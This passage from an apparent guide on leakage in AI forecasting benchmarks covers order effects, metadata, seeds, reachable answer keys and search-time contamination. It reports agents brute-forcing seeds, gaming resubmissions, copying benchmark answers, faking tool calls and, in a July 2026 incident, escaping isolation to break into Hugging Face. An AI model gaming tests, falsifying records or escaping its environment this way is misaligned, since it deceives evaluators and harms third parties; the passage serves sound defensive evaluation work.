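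### Order and shared sessions

Suppose the laboratory sorts its 200 coin flips by result, so that 100 heads come before 100 tails, and the harness shows the model the correct answer after each prediction. A model that repeats the last result will make at most two mistakes, one on the first flip and one where the tails begin. Without feedback, a model could still exploit the sorting by predicting heads for the first half and tails for the second. It would get every flip right, or every flip wrong if the tails came first. If the evaluator shuffles the flips, both strategies score about 50%.

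The order of rows in a dataset can reveal their labels, which is an old problem in data science. *Data leakages*, a set of course notes on machine learning competitions, warns that neighbouring rows may share a label and recommends shuffling them. Daily Oracle could have a similar problem if a test kept its true-or-false questions in the order they were written, because the answer to the first question from each article would usually be Yes and the answer to the second No. A model could learn this pattern from solved examples in its prompt or from a published copy of the dataset in its training text.

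Shuffling is not enough if the model sees related questions in one session. For example, if one question asks whether Rivera will win her party's primary in June and another asks whether she will beat Chen in the general election in November, the second reveals the answer to the first, wherever it appears in the list. Running each question in a separate session prevents this, provided that the agent cannot carry notes between sessions. Even then, if the information cutoff is in May, the evaluator should drop or rewrite the November question, because it reveals by itself that Rivera will be a candidate.

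Balanced pairs cause a less obvious leak. Suppose an honest forecaster gives two independent events chances of 30% and 10%, and then learns that exactly one of them happened, because the evaluator always writes one Yes and one No question per article. The chance that it was the first event is

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 79%

and the chance that it was the second is 21%. On such pairs, the forecaster's expected Brier score improves from 0.29 to 0.16 without any knowledge of the events. Separate sessions prevent this as well, because the forecaster no longer sees the other half of the pair.

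The order of training questions can also leak information. Paleka and colleagues describe a model that trains on a question about who won an election before one about who won the primaries. Training in date order avoids this, but they argue that it teaches the model to predict only a short way ahead. The practical effect may be small, since Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between training in date order and in random order.

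### Identifiers, timestamps and missing values

A question usually comes with metadata, such as an identifier, a category, several dates and a source, and any of these can depend on the outcome. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* collected each Polymarket question's creation date, closing date, resolution time and final outcome. Researchers need all four to build a test, but passing the resolution time to the model would reveal many answers. If a question about whether something will happen by December resolved in August, it almost certainly resolved Yes. A file's modification time can reveal the same thing to an agent if the harness updates each file when its question resolves.

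An identifier can also leak the result. Some programs create identifiers by hashing, which always turns the same text into the same string of characters. If the hashed text includes the result, an agent that can run code could hash "flip 37: heads" and "flip 37: tails" and see which one matches the identifier.

In the news collection that Verma examined, a classifier given only the "subject" field separated real from fake news perfectly, because the real articles used two subject labels and the fake ones used six others. Also, 2,926 of the fake articles were dated outside the period the real ones covered.

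Forecasting sets that combine several sources could have a milder form of this problem. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) used 500 questions from forecasting platforms, of which only 15% resolved Yes. Suppose an evaluator mixes such questions with an equal number of news-based ones, of which 60% resolve Yes. A forecaster who predicts the overall rate of 37.5% for every question gets a Brier score of 0.234. One who sees each question's source and predicts the rate for that source gets 0.184, without reading any of the questions.

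Deleting the revealing fields may not close the leak. Verma removed the metadata, thousands of duplicates, and the news agency name that appeared in 99.2% of the real articles. The F1 score of his main classifier fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814, because the real articles still differed from the rest in writing style.

Organisers of data-science competitions had met this problem years earlier. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues) cites controversies over competitions held in 2010 and 2011. In another competition, Truly Native, participants had to tell sponsored web pages from ordinary ones, and the dates in the archive revealed the answer. According to the course transcript *Leaderboard probing and examples of rare data leaks*, erasing those dates did not solve the problem, because a page's text also shows when it was written. *Target Leakage in Machine Learning* (Guts,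 2018) cites a 2011 Wikipedia competition as a warning that removing user identifiers doesn't make data anonymous. Similarly, a model may recognise a well-known Polymarket question from its wording even after the evaluator has removed its identifier.

Missing values can reveal outcomes even when the fields themselves look harmless. The clearest recent case is *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026), which identifies a language model and its settings from the random-looking sequences of two symbols that the model writes. *FLIPS* calculates statistics for each sequence, many from a standard set of randomness tests, and a classifier uses them to choose among 237 known configurations. Random guessing would be right about 0.4% of the time.

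Some randomness tests give no result for certain sequences, which left 2% to 3% of the values missing. Before separating training from test data, the researchers' code filled each gap with the average for the configuration that had produced the sequence. Every gap for a given statistic and configuration therefore contained the same number in both sets, and the classifier could use that number as a label. On average, about 77% of the sequences had at least one filled-in value.

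The first version of the paper reported an accuracy of 96.2% from eight sequences. Researchers at another laboratory then found a leak, and according to the erratum, the same method reaches 24.6% without it. The corrected paper reports 60.1%, but the researchers had also improved the classifier, added statistics and used more training data. The leak had distorted other findings too. For example, sequences of 0s and 1s had seemed the worst for identifying models only because they had the fewest gaps to fill.

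Richardeau and colleagues now fill each gap in the data with a constant that doesn't depend on the configuration, usually the average over all the training sequences. Filling gaps separately in the training and test data, as UCSB Library advises, would not have been enough, because averages calculated for each configuration would still have revealed the label.

In a forecasting set, the field for the source that confirmed an outcome might contain a news link for events that happened and nothing for those that didn't. If the evaluator deletes the links but leaves the empty fields, a model can still distinguish the two groups, so the evaluator has to remove the whole field from every question.

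### Facts in the system prompt

Many models receive a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's question and can contain facts the model did not learn in training. Paleka and colleagues cite a reported copy of the system prompt for Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The model's training cutoff was November 2024, but the prompt included Donald Trump's inauguration as president on 20 January 2025 and semiconductor export restrictions in 2025. A backtest run through that service would have given the model these facts with every question.

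Providers can update a system prompt at any time, even if the model stays the same, which weakens the protection that comes from choosing events after the model's release. A system prompt that states today's date also helps a model work out which answers nobody could have confirmed yet.

The system prompt may also affect what a model recalls. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when President Biden had met President Xi in 2023, and it replied that it knew of no meeting. When they added a system prompt saying that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They do not count this as proof of later knowledge, because newspapers were already discussing a possible meeting in October and the model could have guessed the date. An evaluator should still use the same system prompt in every run and save its full text. A programming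 interface is safer than a chat service because the evaluator writes the system prompt.

### A check before release

An evaluator can look for all of these leaks before testing any model:

1. List everything the model can see. The most reliable way is to save one complete request as the harness sends it, including the system prompt and any background articles. For an agent, the list should also include file names, sizes and modification times.
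2. Try to predict the outcomes from the metadata alone, then from the question text alone, using the five-part procedure. Position in the list and whether a field is empty should count as metadata. Repeating this with shuffled outcomes shows what score to expect by luck.
3. Shuffle the questions and the answer options. Assign new random identifiers afterwards, because numbers assigned earlier would preserve the old order.
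4. Strip every field that the model doesn't need, including the name of the benchmark, which an agent could search for. It is safer to list the fields the model may see than those it may not, since a later update to the harness could add new ones. Give all files the same modification time.
5. Repeat the second step on the stripped set, then run the model on it with each question in a separate session.

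Coin flips are a useful test only if they pass through the same software as the other questions. If the laboratory types its 200 flips directly into the finished test file, they will have no resolution times, source links or old identifiers, and the model will score at chance on them even if those fields reveal the answer to every other question.

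## Shared seeds and outcomes that can be computed in advance

If a program generates the coin flips, a forecaster that can rerun the program can compute the results without finding a record of them. A pseudorandom number generator starts from one number, the *seed*, and applies a fixed rule to it repeatedly. A toy version multiplies the current number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 16. From the seed 7, it produces 6, 1, 8, 11, 10 and 5. If the harness counts 8 or more as heads, the flips are tails, tails, heads, heads, heads, tails. Anyone who starts from 7 and applies the same rule gets the same six flips.

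Real generators use far larger numbers and more complicated rules, so their output looks random, but no step involves chance. Sharma (2025) points out in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* that machine learning systems that appear random repeat themselves exactly when they start from the same seed. A forecaster without the seed can still do no better than predict 50% for each flip, but one who has both the seed and the code can compute every flip in advance.

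The forecaster also needs the number of draws the harness made before the first flip, which is usually clear from the code. It normally needs a tool that runs code to use this channel. A model without one might still reproduce the first few outputs for a popular seed such as 42, because programming tutorials often print them.

An evaluator who made half of the private draws with a real coin and half with the harness's generator, as suggested earlier, can check for this channel by comparing the model's accuracy on the two halves. If the model beats chance only on the generator's draws, it probably computed them.

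### Visible and default seeds

*MLS-Bench* (2026) is a set of 140 machine learning research tasks. One is a bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards and has to learn which one gives the highest reward. Shao and colleagues used this task to show how a seed can undermine a test of learning under uncertainty. They designed this case as a probe, and their audit of 139 ordinary runs from the benchmark's shorter version found no misleading scores.

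The harness exposed the seed by passing it as a command-line setting. One agent wrote the seed, 42, into its solution. Another tried about 200,000 seeds until one reproduced the numbers describing the first round to within 10⁻¹². It could then recompute the hidden reward settings and pick the best option in every round. The score rose from about 0.4 with a genuine learning strategy to a perfect 1.0.

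The submitted code opened no private files and looked like a good bandit algorithm. But the logs showed at least 200,000 calls that created a random number generator, and code that compared each result with the first round. Shao and colleagues rate predictable generators as the hardest fault to detect, scoring them 5 out of 5 on all five scales, though these ratings are their own judgements. Such faults accounted for only 7 of the 352 misleading runs in the audits they counted. If the fault is as hard to detect as they believe, the true number may be higher.

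Their remedy is to draw seeds from a cryptographic source, so that an agent cannot list the possible values and try them all. Hiding the seed would not have been enough, because an agent could still guess 42 or search for the value.

### How large the seed range must be

A flip that the agent has seen rules out about half of the wrong seeds, because a wrong seed has an even chance of producing the same result. With *S* possible seeds and *n* revealed flips, the number of wrong seeds that still fit is about

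S / 2ⁿ

The agent may see these flips as solved examples in its prompt, as feedback after each answer or in a published practice set. With 200,000 possible seeds and 18 revealed flips, an average of about 0.8 wrong seeds (200,000 / 2^18) still match every revealed flip. An agent that picks at random among the matching seeds will choose the right one about 70% of the time and can then compute every remaining flip. After 25 flips, the chance that any wrong seed still matches is below 1%.

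The table compares three seed ranges. The last column assumes a computer that tests a million seeds per second.

| Possible seeds | Wrong seeds left after 18 flips | Wrong seeds left after 40 flips | Time to try every seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.8 | Almost certainly none | 0.2 seconds |
| 32-bit (about 4.3 billion) | About 16,000 | 0.004 on average | About 72 minutes |
| 128-bit (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) | About 10³³ | About 3 × 10²⁶ | About 10²⁵ years |

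A 32-bit seed is therefore too small for a test that lasts several hours. In principle, 200 revealed flips identify even a 128-bit seed, because almost certainly only one seed would fit them. The longer seed is safe only if finding it takes too long, which requires that the agent have no faster method than trying seeds. The standard generator in many programming languages is designed for simulations, and a program that sees enough of its output can calculate the generator's internal state directly. The evaluator needs a cryptographic generator, which is designed to prevent this.

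How easily an agent can find the seed depends on how many values the seed could have taken, not how many digits it has. Some programs set the seed from the computer's clock. If the clock counts seconds and the agent knows the hour in which the evaluator made the draw, there are only 3,600 candidates, and 12 revealed flips rule out all but about one of the wrong ones.

Other random choices can reveal the seed. Suppose the harness uses the same generator to shuffle the 200 questions before making the flips. If the agent can work out the original order, the new order is enough to identify a 32-bit seed, because there are about 10³⁷⁵ possible orders and only about 4 billion seeds. The evaluator should therefore use a separate, independently seeded generator to shuffle questions and assign identifiers.

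Evaluators can look for weak seeds in their own tests. For example, they can check whether any seed from 0 to 10 million reproduces the first 40 flips, then try clock times around the draw as seeds. A wrong seed matches all 40 flips only about once in a trillion tries, so a match almost certainly means that the evaluator has found the seed and that an agent could find it too.

### One seed for practice and test

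If a harness generates practice flips and test flips from the same seed with the same code, the two sets are identical. An agent that saved the practice results can copy them as its test answers without knowing the seed or running the generator, so even a 128-bit seed doesn't prevent this.

*EdgeBench* (2026), a set of long tasks for agents from the technology company ByteDance, describes a similar fault that its developers found while building it. In one task, an agent had to write a program that makes a simulated two-legged robot walk. At first, the judge scored each submission on a single run, always with the same seed. One submission earned 301.5 points on that run but averaged only about 12 over 100 runs in the agent's own workspace, because it had fitted the conditions that one seed produced. The developers responded by scoring such tasks over several hidden seeds.

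Changing the seed for every attempt causes a different problem if the agent can submit many times and keep its best score. On a task based on the computer game NetHack, an agent removed a fixed seed after recognising that more variable results gave it a better chance of a high score. Over 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its mean was 484. *EdgeBench* now limits the number of submissions and requires waiting times between them. In a forecasting test, the evaluator can fix the number of runs in advance and report their average.

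Practice and test seeds should also be independent of each other, because a test seed of 43 is easy to guess after a practice seed of 42.

### Why evaluators fix seeds

Fixed seeds have legitimate uses. They let other researchers repeat a test exactly, and they make comparisons more precise.

Sharma measured the gain in precision with a simulated economy of 100 households, in which a learning program set the taxes. One version of the program could also pay a universal basic income. Sharma ran both versions on the same 22 seeds, for 44 runs in all. Runs with the same seed tended to have similar outcomes. The correlation between the two versions was above 0.9 for most outcomes, and the lowest was 0.68.

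When two systems vary equally, sharing seeds multiplies the variance of the difference between them by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their results. At ρ = 0.9, the variance falls to a tenth, so 44 runs give as much precision as 440 runs with independent seeds. In one of Sharma's comparisons, the basic income lowered wealth inequality by 0.039 on the Gini scale, which runs from 0 for complete equality to 1. With the runs paired by seed, the 95% confidence interval was −0.052 to −0.027. When Sharma analysed the same results as if the seeds were independent, the interval widened to −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. These results come from one simulator. Pairing would make a comparison less precise if the correlation were negative.

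The equivalent in the laboratory's test is to give every model the same 200 flips. If two models both favour heads, an uneven split of heads and tails shifts their scores in the same direction. This effect cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other, but not when they compare each score with chance. Shared flips are therefore more useful for ranking models than for detecting a leak.

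### Secret seeds disclosed after scoring

An evaluator can keep most of these benefits by using one secret seed for all the models and publishing it after scoring. Others can then regenerate the flips and check the scores.

To show that the seed disclosed after the test is the original one, the evaluator can publish its *hash* beforehand. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length. In practice, nobody can recover an unpredictable file from its string or find two files with the same string. If the disclosed seed produces the published hash, the evaluator didn't swap the seed after seeing the answers.

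A hash doesn't hide a small seed. An agent that can read the hash of a 32-bit seed can recover the seed without seeing any flips, by hashing all 4.3 billion candidates and finding the match. The secret should therefore be a random value of at least 128 bits.

Once the seed is public, the flips are suitable only for practice. To compare a model released next month with the earlier ones, the evaluator can either keep the seed secret until the new model has answered or make new flips and retest all the models.

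Outsiders still have to trust that the evaluator didn't choose the seed for its results. Among 1,000 sets of 200 flips, the set with the most heads will typically have about 123. If the evaluator committed to the seed for that set, a model that always calls heads would appear to beat chance, and the hash would still match.

### Locking the answers before the draw

A public randomness beacon removes the need for that trust. The NIST beacon mentioned earlier publishes a pulse of 512 random bits every 60 seconds. NIST signs each pulse and includes a hash of the previous one, so even NIST could not change an old pulse unnoticed. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* lists random audits as one use, because a public draw keeps auditors from biasing a selection and protects them from accusations of bias.

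Only a future pulse is safe as a seed. NIST warns users never to use pulses as secret keys, and the same applies to secret seeds. A year contains 525,600 public pulses. If the evaluator seeds the generator with one from the past year, an agent that suspects this needs only about 19 revealed flips to narrow the candidates to the right pulse and about one wrong one.

Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues (2019), in *A Reference for Randomness Beacons*, a draft NIST report, set out a procedure for draws that anyone can verify afterwards. Their example is choosing which polling places to audit after an election. A forecasting test can adapt it as follows:

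1. The evaluator writes down which beacon and which future pulse will decide the flips, which program will turn the pulse into flips, how scoring works, and what happens if the beacon misses that pulse. This prevents the evaluator from trying several pulses and keeping a convenient one.
2. The model answers. The evaluator puts its answers and the written procedure into one file and publishes the file's hash before the pulse is due. From then on, nobody can change an answer or the scoring rule without changing the hash.
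3. When the pulse appears, the program computes the seed and makes the flips. The model could not have known them when it answered.
4. The evaluator publishes the file, the program, the pulse and the flips. Anyone can repeat the draw, so the evaluator cannot misreport it.
5. The evaluator scores the locked answers by the written rule, and others can check the result.

The seed in the third step is

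Z = hash(H ‖ R)

where H is the published hash, R is the pulse's random value, and ‖ means that the program joins the two end to end. Including H ties the draw to this particular test. To get as many flips as needed, the program hashes Z once more, then hashes the result together with 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each of these hashes is a large number, which the program can count as heads if it is even and tails if it is odd.

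Publishing the hash in the second step doesn't stop a team from hashing 1,000 sets of guesses and later revealing only the best. The evaluator should announce in advance how many files there will be and where their hashes will appear, and later reveal all of them. Timelock encryption, which drand offers alongside its beacon, makes withholding a file harder because the evaluator publishes the encrypted answers and anyone can decrypt them after a set time.

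A dishonest beacon operator could know the random values in advance. NIST runs its beacon alone, while several organisations run drand jointly. According to Cloudflare, one of those organisations, each participant holds a share of a key, and no group smaller than a set threshold can predict or bias the output. Either beacon is good enough for most forecasting tests.

An evaluator who doesn't need to convince outsiders can replace the beacon with a real coin or the operating system's cryptographic generator, as long as the draw still happens after the answers are locked. If a model beats chance on beacon flips by more than luck explains, and the published hash matches, edited answers and a predictable generator are unlikely causes, so the evaluator should check the scoring program first.

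The test also needs flips made before the run, to check whether an agent can access stored results. The evaluator can make these flips with a real coin or take them directly from the operating system's cryptographic generator, without saving a seed. An agent then cannot recompute the results and could get them only from a stored copy.

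## Answer keys within reach of an agent's tools

If an evaluator stores the results of coin flips where an agent's tools can reach them, the agent can read the results even though nobody can recompute them. For example, it can answer correctly for flip 37 by finding the line "37, heads" in a file or web page.

### Where the answers turn up

The most obvious place for an agent to find the answer key is a results file in its working folder, but there may be other copies. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies the ways test answers reach models. Its examples include solutions written into configuration files and files left behind in containers, the self-contained software environments in which agents often run.

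An agent may be able to recover a deleted results file, because version control programs such as Git keep earlier states of a project. In programming tests, the history may also contain the later change that fixed the bug the agent is supposed to fix. Angulo and colleagues cite research in which agents scored lower once they could no longer see such changes.

The scoring program is another place to look, because some scorers contain the correct answers or a rule that produces them. Results from earlier runs can also reveal the answers. If an old log records that a model called heads on flip 37 and got no point, the coin landed tails. Even a total score can be enough if the agent may resubmit without limit, because it can change one call at a time, see whether the total rises or falls, and work out all 200 results after about 200 submissions.

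Answers can also remain in a computer's memory. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes this fault in KernelBench, which tests whether models can write fast programs for graphics processors. The benchmark did not clear the correct results from the processor's memory, so a submitted program could read them instead of calculating them.

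Other copies of the answers exist outside the test environment. Researchers often publish their question sets with the answers, and other people repost them. Within a company, the answers may be in the document index that the agent searches, or the developer may train the next model on logs of earlier tests, as Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*. Agents that use the open web can also leave traces on it. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that search engines index these traces, so each round of testing leaves more for later agents to find.

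### Benchmark copies in search results

*Search-time contamination* occurs when an agent searches during a test and finds material that was derived from the test and gives clues to the answer. A news page that reveals an election result is a different problem, because the page was not derived from the test.

In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues gave the first account of search-time contamination. They tested three Perplexity search agents on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, and on the benchmarks SimpleQA and GPQA. They flagged a question if the agent had retrieved a page whose web address contained both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name. Hugging Face is a site where researchers share datasets and models. The agents retrieved such pages for about 3.4% of the HLE questions, 1% of the SimpleQA questions and 2% to 4%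 of the GPQA questions.

In one case, Sonar Deep Research worked out its own answer, found a different one in a copy of HLE, and submitted that one instead. The official copy of HLE was behind an access form, but users had reposted it without one.

On HLE, Sonar Deep Research scored over 20% higher on flagged questions than on the rest. The flagged questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and asked them again. Accuracy fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the copies had raised the overall HLE score by about half a point (3.4% × 15). That is small, but Han and colleagues note that only 2.2 points separated two of OpenAI's models on HLE.

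The GPQA results show why the second run was necessary. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, Sonar Deep Research did worse on the questions it had previously found there. The first run alone had suggested that the copies did not help, because the agents did no better on flagged GPQA questions than on the others.

Checking web addresses gives a rough count. It misses copies on other sites or under unfamiliar names, and it can flag a page that contains no answers. When Han and colleagues limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA also fell. Later pages seem to have helped, though the date filter was incomplete. The researchers also tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and these agents almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. Their search tools may have been unable to read the site's dataset previews, so these results from mid-2025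 may not apply to newer tools.

### Deep research agents and medical exams

A study from June 2026, *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, looked at what the retrieved pages contained. It distinguishes three levels:

- Benchmark metadata: the search returns addresses that point to test material, such as a dataset's name or an exam-preparation site.
- Question context: a page the agent opens contains the wording of the question or the passage it came from, but no answer.
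- Explicit answers: the page contains both the question and its correct answer.

The researchers detected metadata by matching web addresses against a list of patterns, and question context by measuring the longest stretch of text a page shared with the question. To detect explicit answers, they asked a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, whether the page paired the exact question with the correct answer. In a manual check of 160 questions from one benchmark, the model found 83% of the explicit answers, with no false positives.

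The main tests ran Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent that records every search and page visit, on six sets of medical and biological questions. The table shows how often it retrieved an explicit answer and how it scored with and without web search.

| Benchmark | Questions | Explicit answer retrieved | Score without search | Score with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) | 89.0% | 91.3% |
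| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 (7.7%) | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) | 28.5% | 40.6% |
| HLE, biology and chemistry | 149 | 3 (2.0%) | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3.0%) | 73.2% | 76.2% |

MedMCQA is by far the worst affected, with answers retrieved for nearly a quarter of its questions. It dates from 2022 and draws on Indian medical entrance exams, which many revision sites and forums reproduce. MedQA is two years older, so age alone doesn't explain the difference.

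Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on the HLE questions. That figure appears to be the difference between Tongyi's overall score of 24.8% and its 20.8% on questions for which no benchmark metadata turned up. Copied answers can explain at most two of those four points, because the agent retrieved explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions. The questions with and without metadata may also differ in difficulty.

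The effect on MedMCQA may have been larger. Tongyi got 95% of the 507 leaked questions right, compared with 85% of the others. If it would have scored 85% on the leaked questions without the leak, the leak raised its overall score by about 2.4 points. If it would have scored only 72.5%, its average without search, the leak added 5.4 points.

Search also helped the agent legitimately. It raised the agent's MedXpertQA score by 12 points, although the agent retrieved explicit answers to fewer than 1% of the questions.

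The lower levels of contamination don't reliably indicate an inflated score. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent did worse on questions for which metadata turned up. The address patterns include common words such as "test" and "question", so an agent that is stuck may trigger them more often because it searches more. Finding the question without its answer didn't consistently help either.

The researchers also ran three commercial agents on 100 MedQA questions. For 60 of them, Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing the question and its answer. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leak can't have added more than about two points. On fair coin flips, access to 60% of the answers would raise an agent's expected score from 50% to 80%.

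### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards for the test. On 26 August, OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, each published a report on the incident. Angulo and colleagues compare the two reports.

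According to METR, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined the attack. In its first statement, in July, OpenAI said the agents had broken in to obtain the test's solutions. METR judged that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked, and it found no connection between Hugging Face's systems and the test's targets. Angulo and colleagues do not resolve the disagreement.

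Both reports say that the agents had worked out from the benchmark's published code how it generated its answers, much as an agent with a seed can recompute coin flips. They therefore had less need of an answer key. According to METR, the agents carried on because they wrongly believed the scorer also checked how they had found each answer. The investigators didn't examine the final submissions, so nobody has established whether any scores were affected.

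A forecasting test can avoid part of this problem by separating the scoring rule from the outcomes. The formula for the Brier score contains no information about the result of flip 37, so the evaluator can explain the scoring fully to the agent, which gives the agent less reason to investigate. It is unclear whether this would have prevented the attack.

The incident also shows that agents without internet access can still exchange information through a service their environments share. Runs that must stay independent therefore need separate services as well as separate files.

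Evaluators also can't rely only on records that the agent could have altered. METR estimated that over 7% of the transcripts it studied contained deliberately faked tool calls. The fakes it found were small and conspicuous, and a search for subtler ones found none, but successful tampering might leave no trace in a transcript. Monitoring from outside the environment provides separate evidence, but someone must act on it. OpenAI first saw unauthorised internet access in late May but didn't connect it to the break-in at Hugging Face until 20 July.

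Angulo and colleagues conclude that isolation can fail against a capable system, but that one incident says nothing about how often.

### What a private test set does not prevent

Angulo and colleagues sort contamination into five types by the defences that each one gets past.

| Type | How the answer reaches the model | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Training data contains the test item | Keep the test set private |
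| Derivative | Training data contains the source of the item | Check where items come from |
| Temporal | Training data reports the later outcome | Ask about outcomes still open at the training cutoff |
| Distributional | Training data contains many items with the same pattern | Vary the items or generate new ones |
| Acquired | The agent finds the answer during the test | Isolate the environment and review the logs |

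A private test set prevents only direct contamination. A model may still have learned who won an election from its training data, and an agent may still find an answer key that the evaluator left in its folder. Acquired contamination also depends on the individual run. Turning on web access can contaminate a run on questions that were safe before, so a benchmark's developers can't guarantee that other people's scores are clean.

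Zhu and colleagues developed the *Agentic Benchmark Checklist* after studying 17 benchmarks. It includes checks on whether a benchmark clears old data before each task, whether it fully isolates agents from the correct answers, and whether its developers have taken steps against contamination.

Two of the ten benchmarks assessed have protection against one kind of leak but not another. Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, keeps its answers in a separate container that the agent can't access directly, but has no measures against contamination. SWE-Lancer, which tests models on freelance programming jobs, has a private test set but left its test files within the agent's reach in a password-protected archive. An agent could replace the files without the password and score 100% without doing any of the work.

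In a forecasting test, an agent that can write to the answer key could replace the outcomes with its own predictions. The evaluator should therefore keep a copy of the key elsewhere and compare the two before scoring.

### Defences and their gaps

The most useful precaution is to score on a separate machine. The agent's environment contains only the questions, and its answers go to a machine whose files it can't read or change. That machine should return no scores until the run is over, or the agent could learn the outcomes by resubmitting. The agent could still find copies of the results elsewhere, such as on a web page or in the project's history.

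An agent has no answer key to copy if the coin flips are drawn after its answers are locked, or if the questions are about events that haven't happened yet. A backtest can't have this protection because its events have already happened. Keeping the key off the harness until scoring stops the agent from copying it, but the agent may still find the outcomes in the news or remember them.

Starting each run from a clean environment, as recommended earlier, doesn't help if the image (the saved template for each environment) contains the answers. The evaluator should search the image, including its version history, for the results file, or build the image from a list of permitted files. The evaluator should also clear external services between runs, since an agent could save notes in an online account and read them in the next run.

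Network restrictions block ordinary web lookups but don't protect answers inside the environment. If the agent may use a few approved sites, those sites must not include the source of the questions. Wang and colleagues tested Valyu Deep Research, which seems to search selected sources, and found no explicit answers to any of 100 MedQA questions. They detected contamination in 65 of 100 questions from PubMedQA, whose questions come from the medical literature that Valyu searches (the paper's main text gives 78%).

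Blocking individual sites is weaker still. The copies that Han and colleagues found were on Hugging Face, but those in the medical study were also on flashcard sites, homework services and forums. A block must also cover search results, because the extract under a link may contain the answer. Blocking is most useful as a supplement to checking the retrieved text for the exact wording of the questions.

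Private test sets can leak when researchers use them. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets by testing closed models through web interfaces. Sending a provider a question about a coin flip doesn't reveal the result, but sending a solved example does, so the evaluator should keep solved examples separate from the scored flips.

Encryption protects a published answer key only while the password stays out of the agent's reach. A harness that decrypts the file inside the agent's environment exposes the answers. If the same input always produces the same encrypted text, encrypting each coin flip separately produces only two different entries, one for heads and one for tails. An agent that learns one result can then work out all the others. Encrypting the whole list at once avoids this.

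Some developers put a canary string, a unique piece of text, in a dataset so that others can recognise the dataset and exclude it from training data. Han and colleagues found copies of HLE and GPQA from which someone had removed the string. Even an intact string doesn't stop an agent from reading the answers during a test.

A decoy answer key can reveal that an agent has access to stored answers, but it doesn't remove that access. The changed-answer test described earlier is one version, and an evaluator can also keep a decoy in place permanently alongside the real test. Suppose the evaluator adds 20 coin flips that never took place, stores invented results for them in the agent's environment, and leaves them out of the score. An agent that matches all 20 has almost certainly read the decoy, since guessing would succeed only about once in a million attempts. A low match rate doesn't show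 that the real key is safe, because the agent might recognise the decoy as a trap or find a copy of the real key elsewhere.

A sensible minimum for most forecasting tests is a fresh environment for each run, scoring on a separate machine, and network monitoring that the agent can't alter. Decoys are easy to add. If the test needs web access, the evaluator should also search the saved pages for the questions and their answers.

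Evaluators seldom say in published results which of these precautions they took. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine model reports, benchmark papers and third-party evaluations. In 21 of the 38 documents, the system could reach information beyond what it had learned in training. Only one of the 21 fully reported a control against the system obtaining the answers. The coders often disagreed on this item, and the share could be anywhere from 0% to 45% depending on how the disputed cases were settled. The paper proposes a disclosure form for each score, on which "unknown" is a valid entry.

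### Is the agent or the test at fault?

Suppose an agent must predict flip 37 and the results file is in its folder. If it opens the file and copies the answer, some people would call that cheating, while others would blame the evaluator for leaving the file there.

Those who blame the test can point out that evaluators give agents tools to find information. Dong and colleagues argue that on the live web, looking things up is part of the ability being tested. An agent that searches for a question and finds the answer has done what a good researcher would do. It may have no way to know that the evaluator wanted a forecast made as if the outcome were unknown. Angulo and colleagues also say that calling a model a cheat describes the outcome, not the model's motive. They don't count an instruction such as "do not look for the answers" as a safeguard, because a test shouldn't depend on whether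 the system being tested obeys.

The case against an agent that copies answers is that its task was to forecast. A user who asks for a forecast of next month's election needs a system that can weigh evidence, since no answer key for that election exists. An agent that knows this and still copies a benchmark's answers has misrepresented its ability. OpenAI's August report similarly classes web searches for benchmark solutions as reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Angulo and colleagues object to that label because it suggests fixing the scorer. A better scorer would not stop an agent from finding correct answers online, but isolating the agent might.

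Blame depends mostly on whether the agent could tell that the information was off limits. If the instructions allow any search and an ordinary query returns the key, the test is at fault. If the instructions forbid opening the results file and the agent opens it, the agent has disobeyed, though the evaluator was also careless. An agent that breaks into another organisation's systems is seriously at fault, however poor the test was. The developer may share the blame for an agent's misconduct if training encouraged it. OpenAI reported, for example, that training had reinforced searching the environment for hidden files and evaluation code.

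In all of these cases, the score cannot be used to measure forecasting, even if the agent did nothing wrong. The evaluator should still state clearly what the agent may not read, so that it is possible to tell an innocent lookup from disobedience. The agent also needs a way to report that it came across an outcome by accident, such as the answer option "I have seen the result". The evaluator can then exclude that question, close the leak, and report how often agents used the option and how often they copied the result without saying so.
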